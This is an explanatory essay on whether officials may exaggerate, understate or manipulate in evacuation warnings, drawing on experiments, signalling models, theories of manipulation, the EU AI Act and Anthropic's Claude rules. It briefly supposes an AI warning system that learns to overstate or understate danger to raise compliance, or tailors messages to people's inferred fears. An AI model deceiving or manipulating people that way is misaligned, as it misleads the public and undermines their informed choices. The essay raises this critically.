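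On these numbers, about ten people left partly because of the warning and one stayed because of it, so the warning probably did more good than harm that day. But nobody received a milder warning for comparison, and some of the ten might have left anyway. Nearly 30% never heard the statement, so a wider broadcast might have achieved more than stronger wording. The interviews also missed anyone who stayed and died, and Ike killed more than 100 people in Texas and Louisiana.

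### Experiments with frightening messages

In a 2015 experiment reported in *Is storm surge scary?*, Morss, Cuite and colleagues (2018) showed 1,716 residents of coastal Connecticut, New York and New Jersey a warning about an imaginary hurricane due in two days, with winds of up to 130 miles per hour. They randomly varied what else the warning contained. A *fear message* used strong, personal language about the threat to the lives of people who stayed. A *high-impact message* described severe damage to homes and neighbourhoods in less personal terms. Everyone also read that evacuation works and how to do it.

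On a seven-point scale, the fear message raised people's stated likelihood of leaving from 4.87 to 5.15, and the high-impact message raised it from 4.84 to 5.16. The fear message also raised ratings of how overblown the information was, from 3.17 to 3.35, while the high-impact message had no significant effect on those ratings. Surprisingly, the high-impact message made people more worried and afraid than the fear message did.

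These effects are real but small, each explaining less than 1% of the variation in people's intentions. Seeing this scenario first in the survey, rather than second, third or fourth, lowered intentions by at least 0.67 points, more than twice the effect of either message. Whether people had left before Sandy predicted their answers far better than the wording did. The backlash was small too, since the fear message didn't reduce people's trust in the source or make them rate the information as more misleading.

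The stronger messages had similar effects on people at high and low risk, so officials who used them could expect more shadow evacuation too. Morss and colleagues had also expected mentions of storm surge to make people in evacuation zones more willing to leave, but they did not.

Demuth, Morss and colleagues describe an earlier survey in Miami-Dade County that tested a message saying that the storm surge would be violent and deadly and that anyone who stayed in an area at risk "may die". *Understanding public hurricane evacuation decisions and responses to forecast and warning messages* reports that people who read it were more willing to leave. Morss, Demuth and Lazrus (2016) caution that such messages can also have unintended effects.

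All of these people were responding to an imaginary storm. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment conducted during actual threatening weather. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either standard warnings or *impact-based warnings*, which describe the likely damage as well as the weather. The National Weather Service uses impact-based warnings for tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. They changed behaviour no more often than the standard ones. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, which suggests that the threat itself was frightening enough. The experiment wasn't specific to tornadoes, so it doesn't settle whether the wording helps there.

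Frightening language may help more when people underestimate a particular storm. *Fear Language in a Warning Is Beneficial to Risk Perception* found that such language had the most influence when a hurricane was weakening, and suggests using it when a storm that sounds mild is still extremely dangerous. In that case, the frightening message is also accurate. These experiments tested how strongly to describe a danger, and an official can describe a real danger strongly without exaggerating it. None of them compared a true warning with a false one.

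Officials who overstate the danger may be appealing to the wrong belief. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, worry and fear explained much less of people's intentions to evacuate than did the belief that leaving would protect them.

### How often people will believe an order

Even if strong wording works once, people may learn that officials use it to overstate the danger. Economists study this with models of *signalling*, in which one party knows more than another and chooses what to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far a speaker can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly how the speaker chooses what to reveal.

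Suppose 20 of every 100 storms are severe and 80 are mild. Officials can tell which is coming and residents can't. Residents leave only if they think the chance of a severe storm is at least 50%, so without any warning they stay. If officials order an evacuation in every severe storm and in a share *q* of the mild ones, the chance that an order means a severe storm is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*q*)

If *q* is a quarter, officials send 40 orders, 20 of them for severe storms. An order then has a 50% chance of being for a severe storm, which is just enough for residents to leave. If *q* is a half, officials send 60 orders and the chance falls to 33%, so nobody leaves, even in the 20 severe storms.

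The residents' threshold can also be used to work out how much the extra orders harm them. Someone who leaves when the chance of a severe storm reaches 50% must think that staying through one is twice as bad as evacuating. If each evacuation counts as one unit of harm and each severe storm at home counts as two, the totals are as follows.

| Officials order evacuation in | Orders per 100 storms | Chance of a severe storm, given an order | Severe storms in which people leave | Total cost to residents |
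|---|---|---|---|---|
| No storms | 0 | No orders | 0 | 40 |
| Severe storms only | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Severe storms and a quarter of mild ones | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Severe storms and half of mild ones | 60 | 33% | 0 | 40 |

Ordering evacuation in a quarter of mild storms gets people to leave in every severe one, but by the residents' own reckoning, they are no better off than they would be without warnings. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has the same result. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor designs investigations that lead her to convict 60% of all defendants. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

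In the evacuation example, officials who only want people out of severe storms gain nothing from the extra orders, because the honest rule already achieves that. Officials are tempted to exaggerate when they want residents to leave at risks the residents would choose to accept. Suppose, more realistically, that forecasters are unsure, and put the chance of severity at 80% in ten storms and 40% in another twenty. Residents who knew these figures would leave for the first ten storms and stay for the other twenty, eight of which would turn out severe. If officials send the same order in all thirty, a storm with an order has a 53% chance of being severe (16 in 30), and everyone leaves every time.

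That is a better argument for officials than any based on the Ike warning. Officials get people out of eight additional severe storms but also cause twelve additional needless evacuations, and nobody has to believe anything false. But residents would have stayed in all twenty storms if they had known the odds, so officials have replaced the residents' judgement of acceptable risk with their own.

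### Commitment and a public rule

The calculation works only if officials commit to the rule in advance and residents know what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must by law report whatever the investigation finds, but an emergency manager usually has no such constraint. On the day of a mild storm, the manager can send the same order as for a severe one. Residents who expect this will give orders less weight, and if an order came with every storm, it would leave their belief at 20%, where it started. *Persuasion via weak institutions* makes the same point about a central bank, whose messages firms are less willing to take at face value when its credibility is weaker.

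Exaggeration can work for a while if officials keep their rule for sending orders secret. If residents think officials send orders only in severe storms, they will leave in all 60 cases in the table's last row, believing the danger is certain when its chance is 33%. Once they count the mild storms, they will stop leaving. If officials publish the rule, residents know from the beginning what an order means.

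Commitment could be easier for AI systems than for officials, because developers can fix the *message policy* (the rule that decides which message goes out in which situation) and auditors can compare it with what the system sent. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform whose algorithm gives customers probability forecasts. Customers respond less to the forecasts when the platform faces only a small penalty for forecasts that don't match reality, but a large penalty lets the platform do as well as if it had committed in advance. An agency could create such a penalty by publishing how often events happened alongside the probabilities the system had stated, and by withdrawing the system if those probabilities drifted above the observed frequencies.

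### Protecting a reputation

The usual long-run argument against exaggerating is that it weakens the response to later warnings. Evidence for this cry-wolf effect in real warnings is mixed, and even in theory, caring about its reputation doesn't always give an agency reason to be honest. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency that receives private early information about repeated threats and wants people both to respond properly today and to trust its information next time.

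In Alizamir and colleagues' model, an agency with a very low reputation plays down threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. An agency with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation worsens. Only an agency with a moderate reputation reveals everything it knows. This is a theoretical result about what serves the agency, which they offer as a possible explanation for some real false alarms and omissions.

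An AI system that aims for the highest compliance over many years could still learn to overstate or understate the danger. Officials who want it to be honest need an *honesty constraint*, a limit on what the system may say or imply that holds even when breaking it would raise compliance.

### Acting on a low probability

Officials can order people to leave when disaster is unlikely without exaggerating at all. A precaution is worth taking when

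probability of harm × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

If drowning at home is 20 times as bad as an evacuation, leaving makes sense whenever the chance of drowning at home is above 5%. Penny, Alaka and colleagues explain that American forecasters already use a model that gives probabilities as their main guide for issuing storm surge watches and warnings.

An official who orders an evacuation when the chance of deadly flooding is 10% can say, "There is about a 1 in 10 chance of deadly flooding on your street. We are ordering everyone out now because the road will flood before we can be sure." No deadly flood will follow nine in ten of these orders, but the message will have been accurate every time. An official who believes the chance is 10% but writes "deadly flooding is likely" has lied, even though the order is equally justified. To tell an honest warning from an overstated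 one, a reviewer needs a record of the forecaster's probability from before anyone drafted the message.

Wording can overstate the danger without being false. "A surge of up to 25 feet" can be true when forecasters expect 12, but many readers will take 25 as the forecast. Giving both figures, with the chance of the higher one, prevents this misreading.

People who read that the chance of danger is "1 in 10" may stay. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how people respond to stated odds. American students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw only the probability of loss, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both, with 30 students in each version.

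| Students who paid when paying was the better choice | Probability only | Recommendation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection cost 75 tokens | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Protection cost 25 tokens | 78% | 87% | 83% |

When protection was expensive, students followed a recommendation given without the odds much less often, partly because false alarms damaged its credibility more. In a follow-up, explaining how the recommendation was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the odds. The recommendation alone did better when protection was cheap. An evacuation order resembles the expensive version because most people stay unless something persuades them to go, but it also resembles the cheap version because officials often act on low probabilities. Giving the order and the odds together came close to the better result in both versions, so it is the safer choice. But the stakes were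 a few cents a round, and the experiment can't show how many families would leave home if told the odds were 1 in 10.

If too few people would follow an honest evacuation order, officials can make leaving easier so that people are willing to leave at a lower risk. In the storm example, suppose free buses and shelters halved the cost of evacuating. Residents would then leave if the chance of a severe storm were at least 25%, instead of 50%. They would follow orders even if officials sent them in every severe storm and up to three-quarters of mild ones. Officials could therefore act earlier without misleading anyone.

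### Playing the danger down

Officials are sometimes tempted to understate the danger. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that authorities around Galveston are wary of causing "mass hysteria" when they decide how to describe a storm. Lindell and Perry, however, found that panic is rare. Officials might also play down a fire to keep neighbours off a road, or a shortage to stop people from emptying the shops.

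The early COVID-19 advice on masks is the best-known disputed case. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, urged Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not effectively protect the general public but that a shortage would endanger health workers. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public. Critics think officials understated the benefit of masks to protect hospital supplies, and note that Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser, later said the shortage had been a concern. Defenders reply that there was little evidence for public masking at first, and that officials changed the advice as they learned how readily people without symptoms spread the virus.

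Both accounts may be partly right, since a real shortage can make officials too ready to accept weak evidence that nobody needs the scarce item. Officials could have given the two reasons separately: "We don't yet know how much a mask would protect you. Hospitals are running out, so please leave masks for them." Some people would have bought masks anyway, but officials would not have had to reverse a confident claim five weeks later.

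False reassurance is harder for the public to detect than a false alarm. In the storm example, suppose nervous residents leave unless the chance of a severe storm is below 10%, and officials announce "no need to leave" in all 80 mild storms and 8 of the 20 severe ones. The chance of a severe storm after that announcement is 8 in 88, or about 9%, so even these residents stay. Officials could hide two-fifths of the severe storms before nervous residents had reason to stop listening, whereas the limit on false alarms was much tighter. Officials therefore can't count on public scepticism to stop them from giving false reassurance.

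They have better ways to keep people at home. Cuite and colleagues found that naming the flood zone in an evacuation message reduced intentions to leave among people who didn't need to go, without playing down the danger. Promising to warn people promptly may help too. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) model panics and show that a reliable alert of impending disaster makes it rational for everyone in the model to wait for the alert and then follow it. The model is mainly meant for financial panics, and people near a wildfire will wait only if they trust that the alert will reach them in time.

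### When there will be no next warning

Suppose a town lies below a dam that will fail at most once. The official in charge believes there is a 40% chance that it will fail tonight and considers announcing 90%. The trade-off in Alizamir's model disappears because there is no later warning whose credibility needs protecting, so only tonight's response counts.

Part of the long-run argument still holds, because whether residents believe an order depends on what they think officials generally do in such cases. If officials everywhere overstated rare disasters, people in this town could learn that from the news and discount the first warning they heard. A single official can still gain by exaggerating while others are honest, but only by relying on trust the others have earned.

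One-off cases are even rarer when an AI system issues the orders. If 500 counties use the same system and each faces such a disaster once a century, the system issues about five of these orders a year. No town receives a second one, but the system soon has a public record that residents of the next town can look up.

Exaggeration can also do harm on the night itself. A nurse deciding whether to move patients on ventilators needs the real probability, because the move may kill some of them. People who have reached high ground will get further instructions, such as when to return, and may doubt them if they learn that the first message was exaggerated. The truth would also frighten most people enough: "There is a 40% chance that the dam will fail tonight. If it does, water will reach Main Street in 20 minutes."

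Someone defending exaggeration can remove these complications too, by supposing that leaving carries no risk, that nobody will ever learn the true figure and that announcing 90% would save people whom announcing 40% would not. Then the consequences favour the lie. The remaining objection is moral. The residents were entitled to decide about their own lives using what officials knew, and the official took that decision from them. Anyone who counts only lives saved will find this unconvincing. But officials can hardly ever know that they are in such a case, and a rule permitting exaggeration there would in practice permit it whenever an official or software was confident enough.

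## Telling persuasion from manipulation

An official who never lies about the danger can still influence people in ways they would resent. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing, exploiting or misleading a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The dispute matters because someone drafting an evacuation order can't follow a rule against manipulation without knowing which sentences would break it.

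### Five test messages

Suppose a river will flood a town tonight and officials have ordered everyone in the low-lying streets to leave. In the last flood, 3,000 people stayed at home and nine of them died. A tenth person died on the road. Officials are considering five additions to the order, and every sentence in them is true.

| Short name | What officials would add |
|---|---|
| Drowning | "Fast water can knock you down before it reaches your knees. People drowned in their own hallways last time." |
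| Neighbours | "Most of your neighbours have already left." |
| Statistic | "Nine of the ten people who died last time had stayed at home." |
| Arm | "If you stay, write your identity number on your arm in permanent ink." |
| Tuned | "You could be trapped in the dark with nobody to hear you", sent only to people whose online activity suggests a fear of being trapped |

The statistic is true but leaves out that 2,991 of the 3,000 people who stayed survived. *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021) traces the arm message to a New York Times column from September 2005, just after Hurricane Katrina, which proposed telling people who refused to leave to write their social security number on their bodies with a marker pen.

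### Four accounts of manipulation

The common idea that manipulation *bypasses reason* is hard to turn into a definition. The clearest case would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, because a hidden "Drink Coke" would change what someone bought without giving them anything to think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains that, taken literally, the idea excludes guilt trips and nagging, since the target can still think about what to do. A looser version, covering any nonrational influence, includes too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs work on people's feelings even when they already know the facts, but few people would call them manipulative.

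*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. It holds that a belief should be true and relevant, a desire should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and an emotion should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to move another person away from these standards, as the manipulator understands them. Noggle's best example is Iago, who draws Othello's attention to red herrings and stirs up a jealousy that Iago knows is unfounded. The account also explains why some emotional appeals are acceptable. Describing starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves, is moral persuasion.

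Open peer pressure is a counterexample, since a teenager whose friends push him to smoke may not be deceived about anything. Noggle has since argued that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because the target gives in against their better judgement. Another difficulty is that, on the 1996 account, a racist who sincerely believes his listeners should fear a minority is not manipulating them. Noggle accepts this and says the racist is wrong for other reasons.

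Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. They define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically exploits weaknesses in how people decide, such as their tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. A website that learns what makes each visitor anxious and uses it to sell them things fits this description.

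People can be manipulated openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels her trip. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that he pressured her without manipulating her, since she could weigh his behaviour like any other consideration. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done exactly the same thing.

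Klenk argues that manipulation is *indifference to reasons*. A sender manipulates someone by trying to get them to do something without caring whether the method shows them a reason to do it. Even if the person has an excellent reason to leave and the sender knows it, the message is manipulative if the sender didn't care whether it revealed that reason. Klenk originally called such influence "careless", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully.

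This account covers the father's guilt trip, and it applies well to software that picks whatever gets a response. But it also covers much harmless behaviour. A parent who distracts a toddler from a hot stove with a toy doesn't care whether the toy reveals anything about burns. Klenk accepts that such cases are manipulation and says manipulation is often permissible. Anyone who adopts his definition therefore needs a separate argument to show that a particular message is wrong.

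### Where the accounts disagree

| Message | Bypassing reason | Trickery (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning | Only on the loose version | No, if the fear fits the danger | No | No, if officials chose it to show the danger |
| Neighbours | Only if people copy without thinking | No, if officials think it is good evidence | Possibly, since people may not notice its pull | No, if officials chose it as evidence |
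| Statistic | No, because people reason from it | Yes, if officials know the omission misleads | Yes, because the omission is hidden | Yes, if officials chose it only for its effect |
| Arm | Only on the loose version | Yes, if it suggests more danger than officials believe | No, unless officials hide its purpose | Yes, if officials chose it only to shock |
| Tuned | Only on the loose version | Yes, if it inflates the fear | Yes, if people don't know about the tuning | Yes, if officials chose it only because it works |

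The drowning message is acceptable under every account of manipulation except the loosest, which is a reason to distrust that account. In the experiments described earlier, messages like it only slightly increased people's stated willingness to leave.

The statistic message shows what the bypassing account misses. Readers think about the number and draw a conclusion, but officials have chosen the number so that the conclusion will be too strong. Someone might defend them by pointing out that a 360-character alert can't contain every figure, so officials have to select something. The Stanford entry answers a similar defence with a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Officials also have an honest alternative here: "Of 3,000 people who stayed last time, nine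 died. This flood will be higher." (They can include the second sentence only if forecasters expect it.)

The accounts disagree most about the tuned message. Suppose some people really could be trapped in the dark, and the message makes them no more afraid than the danger warrants. On Noggle's account, officials have done nothing manipulative, but on the hidden-influence account they have, because the recipient doesn't know that a system inferred a private fear and used it. The second verdict seems better, because a man who later learned why he got that message while his neighbour got one about road closures would have a fair complaint, even if every word was true.

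On both Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, the same words can be manipulative from one official and acceptable from another, so a reviewer who sees only the text can't always tell which they are. Noggle thought this made manipulation a poor target for blame, because outsiders can rarely know what someone intended. Officials can reduce that problem by recording why they chose a message. According to the Stanford entry, philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate people if it has no intentions. One proposal is to call its influence manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it.

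Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined, or even needs to be. Barnhill, for example, argues that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the specific feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. This approach suits emergency messages well. A reviewer can see that the arm message implies that death is likely without deciding whether it is manipulation. If officials put the risk of dying at 0.3%, the message breaks an honesty constraint.

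### The Hiroshima experiments

Researchers in Japan have tested messages similar to the neighbours and arm messages. Landslides killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, and the prefecture responded with a large education campaign. The share of residents who had checked their evacuation shelter and route rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. But when heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74% of people evacuated, according to Ohtake.

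Because so few people were leaving, officials could not truthfully say that most neighbours had gone. In *Early Evacuation Promotion Nudges for Heavy Rain Disasters*, Ohtake, Sakata and Matsuo (2020) therefore tested a different social message. They told people that most past evacuees had left because others around them were leaving, then added either a "gain" ending, "If you evacuate, you can save the lives of people close to you", or a "loss" ending, "If you do not evacuate, you are putting people's lives at risk".

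In March 2019, 5,598 residents answered a survey about an imagined disaster, and each saw one of six messages at random. Besides the two social messages, one asked people who had to stay at home to wear something that would help identify them, two were about food and blankets at the shelter, and the control was a general message that the prefecture already used. Eight months later, the researchers asked the same people what they thought of three of the messages and received 4,254 replies.

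| Message | Would go to a shelter | Felt peer pressure | Felt repelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.2% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Your leaving saves others (gain) | 35.7% | 8% | 3% |
| Your staying endangers others (loss) | 39.5% | 17% | 11% |
| Wear something that identifies you | 31.3% | 12% | 9% |
| Shelter has food and blankets (gain) | 32.6% | Not asked | Not asked |
| You may not get food or blankets (loss) | 33.6% | Not asked | Not asked |

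The share of people who said they would stay even if ordered to leave was also lowest for the loss version of the social message, at 9.6%, compared with 12.7% for the gain version and 22.0% for the control. *The Heterogenous Effects of Nudges to Promote Early Evacuation* (Kitano and Otake, 2022) reanalysed the experiment and concluded that the original analysis had understated the messages' effects by two to four percentage points, and that the loss version was still the strongest.

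The comparison with the control probably makes all five messages look more effective than they are. The control described Hiroshima's rainy season and urged people to learn about past damage and act when danger was imminent, but it never mentioned evacuating or going to a shelter. A plain "Go to the shelter when officials tell you to" might have done much better. Comparing the gain and loss versions is more informative because their wording differs only in the conclusion.

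After eight months, people who had seen the gain version were about four percentage points more likely than the control group to say they would leave if ordered, about five points more likely to have stored food and water, and five to six points more likely to have prepared an emergency kit. These effects are small, and several only just passed a lenient statistical test. However, the gain group did better than the control group on all five measures of awareness and preparation that Ohtake reports. The loss version had a stronger effect at first, but after eight months it had little effect, except possibly on storing supplies and deciding when to leave.

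The prefecture had meanwhile adopted the gain version for its real evacuation messages, and about 40% of respondents in each survey group recognised it. This exposure could have narrowed the differences between the groups.

Nobody has shown that any of the messages made people evacuate. Between the two surveys, 1,882 of 4,214 respondents (45%, although Ohtake's paper gives 65%) received an alert at level 3 or above, and 101 left home in advance. The survey found no difference between messages in the number who left, but with fewer than 20 evacuees per message on average, it could have detected only a very large one. The result therefore doesn't show that the messages were useless.

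Such appeals may also lose their effect when repeated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ohtake and colleagues surveyed 4,241 people four times between April and August 2020, showing them messages about protecting others. The gain version reduced people's reported contact with others in the week after they first saw it, but not in the later surveys. If an agency sends the same moral appeal with every rainstorm, the appeal may have little effect when a river floods.

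### Whether "you are endangering others" is a fair reason

Refusing to evacuate can endanger others in ways that a decent person would want to know about. A parent who stays keeps the children there too, and someone who later calls for rescue may put a crew at risk. Officials who mention these facts are giving people reasons to leave.

The Hiroshima message makes a less direct claim, that neighbours may stay because the reader stays. Good evidence shows that people copy one another, but the effect of one household is probably small. Suppose each household that stays has a one-in-twenty chance of causing another to stay. If both face the same danger, the reader's decision to stay creates one-twentieth as much risk for the neighbours as for the reader's own household. "You are putting people's lives at risk" is then true, but it overemphasises a minor reason. On Noggle's account, this is manipulative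 if officials know they are overemphasising it and want people to feel guiltier than the facts justify.

Messages that use guilt are also unfair to people who can't leave. Telling a woman with no car that she is endangering her neighbours doesn't help her leave. Officials don't know who will read the message, so they should at least include a number to call for transport.

Philosophers who treat manipulation as *pressure* would object to the loss version for another reason. They think a sender can manipulate people without deceiving them, by threatening them with shame or some other penalty if they refuse. The survey gives this objection some support, since 17% of respondents felt peer pressure from the loss version and 11% felt repelled. But feeling pressure doesn't prove that the pressure was improper, because a message can also make people uncomfortable by reminding them of a real duty.

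The gain version also puts pressure on people. In *The psychological impacts of nudge-based evacuation advisories*, Tanaka and Takehashi (2022) ran three studies with 1,330 participants in total. One study compared both versions of an evacuation message with a control. Both versions increased people's intention to leave, but also their guilt and their sense of external pressure. The gain version increased only the kind of motivation in which people act because they accept the value of doing so, while the loss version also increased kinds that depend more on pressure.

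Hiroshima's choice of the gain version therefore seems right. Stated intentions to go to a shelter were about four percentage points lower with it, but it put off far fewer people and had more effect eight months later. An even fairer message would be "People often leave when they see others leave, so going early may help your neighbours too", because it gives the reason without exaggerating the reader's responsibility.

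Truthfully telling residents that most of their neighbours have left raises a smaller problem. This is useful evidence, since neighbours may have seen the river or know the road. But if officials mention departures only when most people have gone, residents get a selective picture over time. Officials can avoid this by publishing the share of residents who have left at fixed times, or by leaving it out altogether. If they publish it, they have to expect that a low figure will keep some people at home.

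### Whether emergencies justify manipulation

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would accept this manipulation, either because saving lives outweighs the wrong or because manipulation isn't wrong in such a case. If officials may manipulate someone to save a city, it seems odd that they may not manipulate someone to save that person's own life.

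*Paternalism*, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good, is also easier to justify in an emergency than in ordinary life. Ohtake notes that people find it hard to judge calmly during a disaster and can't learn from repeated practice when a mistake may kill them. Many also intend to leave but put it off. The Stanford entry describes a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend arguably supports her autonomy by helping her do what she had already chosen. An official could make the same argument for manipulating a resident who planned in June to leave for any flood but hesitates when one comes in September.

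Defenders of autonomy reply that even well-meant manipulation takes a decision away from the person whose life it is. The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes this. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much of ordinary life, including romance, involves manipulation that nobody would want to abolish. But a resident who relies on a misleading figure is less able to achieve her own aims, even though she makes the choice herself. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator serves his own purpose by using another person's ability to respond to reasons, even when that purpose is the other person's happiness. The example of the abused woman also applies only to people who had already decided to leave. Officials sending a message to 40,000 people can't separate them from those who had thought it over and decided to stay.

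A more practical objection to manipulation is that instructions can be wrong. Officials may know the flood forecast better than residents, but they don't know that one resident's mother depends on an oxygen machine or that another lives on the third floor. Residents can correct for this only if the message gives them real reasons to weigh against what they know. A message designed to stop them from weighing those reasons also removes a safeguard when the warning itself is a mistake, as in Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018.

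The terrorist example also differs from an evacuation because the terrorist is trying to kill people and has no right to keep her secret, while most residents who stay mainly put themselves at risk. Officials who allow themselves to manipulate people in emergencies usually decide for themselves what counts as an emergency. They could use the same methods to keep residents at home so that a road stays clear for others, or to protect a mayor from blame. An AI system makes such abuse easier because one person can use it to send thousands of different messages, and no resident sees more than a few of them.

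Even if saving lives can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, the interrogator should still choose an honest method if one would work as well. Officials usually have several honest methods, such as issuing orders earlier, providing buses and giving fuller instructions. No experiment has shown that a manipulative message saves more lives than the best honest one.

Paternalism doesn't require manipulation, either. An official who believes residents should not be free to stay can issue a mandatory order and enforce it as far as the law allows. A mandatory order overrides people more forcefully than a misleading statistic does, but they know who overruled them and why, and can challenge the decision in court or at the next election. The argument from emergencies is therefore a better defence of open orders than of hidden influence. It is strongest for a rescuer facing one confused person as the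 water rises, and much weaker for messages that officials draft in advance for a whole town.

### The publicity test

A common test of a message is whether it would still work, and whether people would accept it, if officials disclosed how it was meant to influence them. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a society should be able to state its principles of justice publicly, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the nudge, applied a similar requirement to governments that use them.

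The drowning message passes easily. Officials could add, "We are describing this because people underestimate fast water", without weakening it. The neighbours message probably passes too. The statistic fails because officials would have to disclose the 2,991 survivors they left out. The tuned message would have to begin with something like "Your browsing history suggests that you are afraid of being trapped", which many people would find intolerable from their county government. The arm message passes if rescuers would use the numbers to identify bodies. If officials only want to frighten people, admitting it would weaken the effect and make the request look like a stunt.

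The test has limits because manipulation can still work when it is done openly, as the father's guilt trip does. Klenk describes a marketing expert approaching thirty who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Innocent influence can also fail when disclosed. An emergency operator who keeps her voice level to calm a frightened caller would spoil the effect by announcing it.

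The question of acceptance is more useful, but officials tend to answer it on the public's behalf. An official who is sure that residents would thank him afterwards is thinking of those who survived a real flood and forgetting those who evacuated for a flood that never came. A majority can also accept a message that a minority finds degrading. In Hiroshima, 11% of respondents reported feeling repelled by the loss version.

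Officials can reduce this guesswork by asking people. Ohtake recommends that governments test messages in advance for both effectiveness and psychological burden. An agency could show residents its standard messages before the flood season, explain why it chose each one, and drop those that many people object to. The alert itself has no room for that explanation, so the agency has to publish it beforehand.

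### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and penalties were due to apply from 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban would not cover an American county warning its own residents.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. They are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which have to be met:

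- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

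The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. A flood at midnight is arguably such a situation. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, but not if the effect was incidental and the company or agency had taken suitable precautions. In this respect, the law is closer to Klenk's account than to Noggle's.

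The ban does not cover an appeal to emotion that is transparent and accurate, so it allows the drowning message. The statistic might count as deceptive and the tuned message as purposefully manipulative, but each would be banned only if it were also likely to cause significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. If a misleading message gets a family out of a house that then floods, it is hard to say that leaving harmed them. The harm is obvious if the message leads a care home to move frail patients needlessly and some of them die, or if it puts so many cars on a road that people closer to the river are trapped. Harm to third parties counts. The ban therefore restrains officials most when their message turns out badly and does little to stop manipulation that gets people to safety, although it is meant to protect autonomy.

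Material distortion will also be hard to judge. The test in EU consumer law is how a practice would probably affect an average consumer, and the Act uses a similar idea. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average person is a poor guide when a system tailors each message to its recipient, as happens with the tuned message. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. It might apply if the fear of being trapped came from a disability or if the system targeted isolated older people, but it also requires significant harm.

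An honest mistake generally does not breach Article 5. Under the guidelines, a generative AI system that produces misleading information by accident is not a prohibited practice if its provider has warned users that this can happen. A European official who published an inaccurate storm graphic like the one in Alabama might show poor judgement without anyone breaking Article 5.

### Rules that AI developers set for their models

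Developers' own rules are stricter in some ways, because they don't depend on harm. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, and it rules out even white lies. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also includes a version of the publicity test, which treats influence Claude would not want to disclose as a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic wants honesty to function almost like an absolute limit, though the constitution doesn't list it as one.

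If Claude sent flood warnings itself, these rules would allow the drowning message and exclude the statistic, even if the statistic would save lives. But the rules concern Claude's own sincere statements. Requested persuasive writing doesn't count as Claude lying, and whether Claude should help with it depends mainly on the likely harms and benefits. The honesty rules therefore don't settle whether Claude should draft the arm message for a county official who asks for it.

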